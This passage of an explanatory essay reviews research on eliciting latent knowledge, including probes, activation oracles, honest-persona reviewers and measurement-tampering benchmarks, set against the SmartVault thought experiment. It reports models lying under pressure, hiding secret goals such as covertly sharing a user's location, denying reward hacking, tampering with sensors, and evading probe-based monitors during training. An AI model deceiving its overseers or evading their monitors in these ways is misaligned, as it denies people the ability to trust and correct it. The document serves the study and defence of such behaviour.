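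The most striking success came from training on examples instead of rewards. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In each, the model answered a high-school question correctly or incorrectly and then, when asked, truthfully said whether that answer was true. They then gave it much longer tasks with a secret goal. For instance, its instructions told it to plan a day trip, share the user's location with an outside email address, and keep the sharing confidential.

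When asked directly about hidden goals, the original GPT-4.1 never reported having one. The trained model almost always did, and it falsely reported one in no more than 1% of cases where it had none. On a combined score for detecting hidden goals and avoiding false alarms, the trained model got 0.98 out of 1 and the original got 0. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details of the hidden goal, depending on the task. Giving the model an innocent cover story to use didn't reduce this in three of the four tasks.

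The original model had the true answer, because the secret goal was in its instructions, but it gave a different one. The trained model's honesty is also some evidence against the human simulator, a reporter that predicts what an observer would conclude. Li and colleagues chose secret goals that were hard for a monitor to spot, so a human simulator would usually have denied having one. The trained model learned to admit its secret goals even though the training conversations contained nothing about them.

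But an honest answer only required the model to repeat its instructions, whereas a direct reporter would have to translate what it had worked out into human terms. The model confessed to what it had been told to do whether or not it had succeeded, and it carried out secret goals as often as before. It was also less forthcoming when asked about harm, and it gave more denials when it was asked for the secret objective in an open question at the start.

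### Comparing statements with beliefs

*The MASK Benchmark* measures lying without training the model to confess. It prompts the model for a fact three times in neutral wording and, for yes-or-no facts, adds two indirect questions to check that the answers are consistent. A consistent answer counts as the model's belief. A separate prompt gives the model a reason to say something false about the same fact, and the benchmark records a lie if the model's statement contradicts its belief. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the benchmark's six kinds of pressure, which include inventing statistics, defending an earlier falsehood, and continuing a draft that contains one.

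The models in the original test date from early 2025 or before. Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (rank correlation 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). A system prompt asking for honesty helped somewhat, raising a small Llama model's honesty score by 12.2 percentage points.

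*The MASK Benchmark* also tested whether GPT-4o would admit to its lies. When follow-up questions removed the pressure to lie, the model's account of whether it had lied matched the benchmark's classification in 83.6% of cases. These experiments show models giving different answers under pressure than they give without it. But the prompts were designed to produce lies, so the results don't show that training on evaluators' approval caused the lies.

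The method works because people already know the facts, and a model has little reason to misstate them when asked neutrally. It would not detect a human simulator in the SmartVault. Asked neutrally about an undetectable theft, the simulator would consistently answer that the diamond was safe. The benchmark would record that answer as the simulator's belief, and count the simulator as honest when it gave the same answer under pressure.

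## Can a model's internal states supply what the score leaves out?

*The MASK Benchmark* compares a model's answers only with its other answers. The model's internal computation is a separate source of evidence. In the SmartVault's predictor, that computation should differ depending on whether the diamond is safe or a theft has been hidden.

Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem covers only training on feedback about behaviour, so it doesn't apply to methods that examine the model's internal state. But access to that state isn't enough, because Christiano and colleagues' reporter had it and could still learn to simulate a person. Anything that reads the state has to learn which part of it represents the diamond, and its trainers can label only the cases they understand.

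### What a linear probe reads

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A *linear probe* turns such a list into a probability. If **h** is the list, the probe computes

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(**w** · **h** + *b*))),

where **w** has one weight for each number in **h** and *b* is a constant. Researchers leave the model unchanged, collect its activations on statements they have labelled true or false, and choose **w** and *b* to give the labels a high probability. This is training with the logarithmic score again, and the label is the observation.

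A probe this simple can't compute what a person would conclude from the footage, so it is safer than a larger reporter. A very strong penalty on the reporter's complexity would have a similar effect. But if the model has already computed the person's conclusion, the probe can read that instead of the truth.

Suppose only two of the predictor's activations matter. The first is 1 if the diamond is there and −1 if it is gone. The second is 2 if people would think it is there and −2 if they wouldn't. In every case that people can label correctly, the two facts agree, so the activations are (1, 2) or (−1, −2). Many choices of **w** separate these cases, but the usual penalty on large weights makes **w** proportional to (1, 2). In a hidden theft, the activations are (−1, 2), and **w** · **h** is proportional to −1 + 4 = 3, so the probe classifies the diamond as present. If the predictor had stored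 the first fact as ±2 and the second as ±1, the same training would have produced a probe that detected the theft.

### Consistency instead of labels

In 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed a way to find a probe almost without labels, called contrast-consistent search. They wrote each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". Let *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ be the probabilities that the probe gives to the two versions being true. The search looks for the probe with the lowest average value of

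(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything.

A probe that reverses every answer has the same loss as the original, so researchers still need a few labels to decide which end of the scale means "true". *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding that this step alone can make some probes with random weights look accurate.

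Levinstein and Herrmann objected in 2023 that truth isn't the only property that reverses when someone negates a sentence, so a low loss doesn't show that the probe has found what the model believes. They also found that probes that worked on ordinary statements could fail on negated ones. That year, Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no feature of a question can achieve the lowest possible loss. For example, a probe could give "yes" a probability of 1 and "no" a probability of 0 if the footage was shot at night, and the reverse if it was shot by day. Whether a *linear* probe can do this depends on what the model's activations contain. In their experiments, the search sometimes found irrelevant features, such as the opinion of a character mentioned in the prompt.

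A human simulator passes the consistency test easily. In the earlier example of a hidden theft, the direct reporter gave a 0.02 probability that the diamond was there, and the simulator gave 0.998. If each assigns the remaining probability to the negation, the direct reporter's loss is 0.0004 and the simulator's is 0.000004. The search would slightly favor the simulator because the person it simulates is more certain.

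### Models trained to answer falsely

To find out how probes behave in practice, Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned models to give wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly. Each model was trained to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt, and to make a particular kind of mistake when the name was "Bob". In the addition task, for example, the model should accept a sum in Bob's prompts only if its first digit is one too high. The researchers fine-tuned eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of questions, which produced 96 models.

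They then trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. In the hardest version, they trained the probe on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested it on the hardest quarter of Bob's, to imitate a situation in which people can label only easy cases.

They measured accuracy as the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A probe trained on Bob's false labels achieved 0.53 on average, and one trained on Alice's correct labels achieved 0.87. The table gives the share of this gap that each method recovered in the hardest test.

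| Method | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on pairs of opposite answers | 75% |
| Difference between the average "true" and "false" activations, on pairs | 72% |
| Logistic regression on the question alone | 68% |
| Consistency search on Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| Consistency search on all the questions | 15% |

Recovering 75% corresponds to a score of about 0.79. When the questions weren't harder than those in training, the best method recovered 89%. Results varied by subject, from 40% on one set of science questions to 92% on two other sets. Probes on the middle layers generalised best, while those on later layers were less predictable.

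Probes trained on Alice's answers mostly didn't give Bob's false answers on Bob's prompts. They would have if they had learned to detect what the model was about to output, which was possible because Alice's outputs are correct. This is good evidence that a model can keep a correct answer in its activations while giving a wrong one. But fine-tuning had taught these models the correct answers from true labels, which nobody could supply for hidden thefts. The experiment also didn't include a feature for what a person would conclude, so it didn't test whether a probe would track that instead of the truth.

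### Sensors that disagree

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the SmartVault into short Python programs. Each program starts with a diamond in a list called the vault. A protector and a robber each run a few lines of code, and three sensors then check the vault's shine, hardness and printed description. In one program, the protector rewrites two of the vault's functions so that they always indicate a diamond, and adds a rock as hard as one. The robber takes the diamond, and all three sensors still indicate that it is there.

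A model with 350 million parameters learned to predict the sensor readings from the code. The researchers trusted the readings for 5,000 simple programs. They had readings but no trustworthy labels for another 20,000. In 10% of those, the diamond was gone although every sensor indicated it was still there.

Their best method trained a probe to separate programs on which the sensors disagreed from trusted programs. If one sensor detects a diamond's hardness but another doesn't detect its shine, something has interfered with a reading. The researchers hoped that successful tampering would produce similar internal states in the model. The probe ranked a real diamond above a successful fake 93% of the time. A probe trained to separate trusted programs from untrusted ones with all-positive readings scored 91%. A third method, which left some of the untrusted programs out of part of the training,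 scored 89%.

Roger and colleagues describe these results inconsistently, saying in one passage that the methods almost match a probe trained on the true labels and in another that none comes close. A companion post, *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, gives the more cautious description for the benchmarks as a whole. On stories about an AI that either makes a profit or fools its auditor, the tampering probe did best but was far from perfect. On code that passed its tests but might still be wrong, no method beat the simplest baselines.

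Even the success with diamonds may depend little on the model's understanding of code. When the researchers replaced Python keywords and common words with random letters, the results stayed about the same. They took this as a hint that the model mostly relied on patterns in the generated programs.

The method also needs some tampering attempts to succeed only partly. A system trained to produce good readings would produce fewer such cases as it improved. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could write examples of partial tampering by hand, or that developers could train a system with weaker penalties for inconsistent readings. If the first successful tampering works in an entirely new way, the examples from both sources may not resemble it.

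### Asking questions about activations

A linear probe answers one question, and researchers have to train another for the next. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, instead trained language models to answer any question about another model's activations. An *activation oracle* is a copy of the model under study with a small set of extra weights. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens, and the program adds one activation to each placeholder. If **v** is the activation from the model under study and **h** is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, the program replaces **h** with

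**h** + ‖**h**‖ · **v** / ‖**v**‖,

which gives the added part the same length as **h**.

The training set had about a million examples, in which the oracle answered questions about a model's instructions, answered yes-or-no questions such as whether a statement was true, or predicted up to 20 tokens before or after the text the activations came from. The researchers trained oracles for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, two smaller open models and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

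They then tested the oracles on models that conceal information. One test used Taboo models, a design introduced in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025). Each gives hints about a secret word but never says it, and the word doesn't appear in its prompt or training data. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined the model's internals. In another test, a model followed a coded instruction without revealing it. The oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of that kind.

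An oracle could succeed by reconstructing the prompt from the activations and then reasoning about the text. To test for this, Karvonen and colleagues taught models facts about 100 invented people and gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a name. Oracles for the three open models correctly answered questions about things like the person's favourite food about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained copies. The oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku was right 35% of the time. The oracles were therefore extracting information that wasn't in the prompt, though not reliably.

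On one of the three secret-keeping tests, a method that used only the model's outputs did better than the oracle. Cywiński and colleagues had also recovered the secret word both with and without examining the model's internals. These planted secrets can be inferred from behaviour, so they aren't a strict test of whether internals provide information that behaviour doesn't.

An activation oracle resembles the SmartVault's reporter more than a probe does, because it answers questions in words and is large enough to simulate a person. All of its training answers are observable, as text or as labels that people supplied, so its training score can't rule out a human simulator either.

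Reliability is a more immediate problem. Karvonen and colleagues found that their oracles were often wrong and usually gave an answer even when uncertain. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) revised the training data and how the oracle receives activations, partly to reduce invented and vague answers. They report oracles that are much better to use but only marginally more capable.

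*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compares five ways of estimating how far to trust an oracle's answer about a secret word, using four oracles with 8 to 27 billion parameters. If an auditor can list the possible answers in advance, the best method is to have the oracle score each one. Otherwise, the best method is to sample 20 answers and measure how often they agree, after tuning the method on five known secret words. The SmartVault's owner could easily list the possible answers, "there" and "gone". But the oracle's confidence may be miscalibrated for thefts that nobody can detect, even if it is calibrated for secrets that people know.

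An oracle that reports nothing unusual may have missed something. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what a model's activations contain from what an oracle can put into words, and studies fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. The wording of a question can also affect the answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks oracles whether a model believes it is in evaluation or deployment, and gives the options in both orders in case the oracle favours the last one.

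### A persona that reviews the model

*Split Personality Training* has a model's honest persona write a review of each answer the main model gives and mark it "pass" or "fail". The test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that an earlier project had trained to exploit invented biases in its reward, such as a preference for country populations in brackets, and to deny doing so.

The researchers saw the risk of training another simulator. If a reviewer who reads only the answer could have written the training reviews, the persona's easiest strategy is to predict that reviewer. They therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the reviews using the model's responses under a neutral prompt and under one that encouraged misbehaviour, and told it which were which. This extra information makes the reviewer harder to imitate, but a persona could still learn to predict what a reviewer with that information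 would write.

| Reviewer | Biased answers caught | Clean answers passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The biased model without the persona | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| The original Llama model | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Honest persona, reading the main model's unaltered activations | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |

A persona trained without examples related to reward hacking also averaged 96.0%. The researchers trained each version once and reported the best result from two to four ways of asking for a review.

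The original Llama model had no information about the invented biases, and a reviewer with a list of them could presumably have found many in the text. The persona's advantage was information about which habits the model's training had rewarded. When the researchers switched the persona on in an empty conversation, it often listed such habits, including asking for tips in German.

That knowledge may come from the model's weights rather than from the computation behind a particular answer. In the best versions, the persona's weights were active while it reread the conversation, so its activations differed slightly from those that produced the answer. Leaving the original activations unaltered lowered the average to 84.8%, or 87.3% with training data from the biased model. The computation behind the answer matters more for the SmartVault, where the owner needs to know about one specific theft.

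Another experiment tried to separate self-knowledge from clues in the text. The researchers trained one persona for a Gemma model on that model's own responses and another on responses from a Qwen model. When they then paired responses with the wrong system prompts, accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points for the first persona and 4.5 for the second. The second persona had no access to how the Qwen model produced its responses, so the researchers attribute the 4.7-point difference to self-knowledge. On this rough estimate, self-knowledge mattered about as much as the clues in the text.

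The persona also outperformed linear probes on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. On kinds of misbehaviour that neither had been trained on, it was right 90.6% of the time, compared with 81.0% for the probes. But personas detected fabricated statistics very poorly without specific training. The researchers suspect that a model may make up a figure without representing it as false, in which case the persona has no latent knowledge to report.

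### Facts that nobody planted

In nearly all of these tests, the experimenters planted the hidden fact or built it into the data. This let them check the results, but it also made the fact easy to put into words. A secret word, a wrong sum and a stolen diamond are all human concepts. If a model used a concept that people lack, nobody could label examples of it to train a probe, and an oracle trained on people's questions and answers might be unable to describe it.

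Planting a fact may also make it easier to find. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their fine-tuning changed only a few aspects of a model's behaviour, whereas training a real assistant changes many. Some of the secret-keeping models were trained on 90% ordinary chat to reduce this problem.

A harder test would use a predictor trained on real records, with one sensor's readings withheld. Researchers would fit a probe for what that sensor measures, using only the cases they could label without it, then compare the probe's outputs with the withheld readings. This would test the probe on a fact that nobody had planted, but still one that a sensor can record. For facts that no sensor records, a probe and a person might disagree with no way to tell which was right. Mallen and colleagues point out that even a probe no more accurate than people can be useful if it makes different mistakes. The owner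 could treat a disagreement as a reason to investigate before approving a plan.

### Training against a probe

If training penalises a system whenever a probe detects tampering, the system can avoid the penalty either by not tampering or by changing its activations so that the probe no longer detects it. For example, if the probe gives no weight to some of the numbers in **h**, training could move the information about the theft into those numbers. Researchers who have trained models against monitors of their internals have found that models can sometimes learn to evade the monitor while keeping the behaviour it was meant to detect. How easily this happens depends on the monitor and on how much of the model the training can change.

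Freezing the predictor prevents its activations from changing, but a search over plans can still find the probe's mistakes. On the diamond programs, Roger and colleagues set a threshold for their best probe without using labels, and 3.8% of the successful fakes got past it. If a search considers 50 plans that involve tampering, and the probe's misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

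1 − 0.962⁵⁰ = 0.86.

The search will choose that plan if its footage looks better than the footage for any honest plan. Roger and colleagues used fixed sets of programs and did not test their detectors against a system trained to evade them. They recommend that test as future work.

Developers could instead use probes, oracles and honest personas only to audit a finished model, so the model never receives a reward based on their output. Some of the pressure would return if developers kept retraining the model until it passed the audit.
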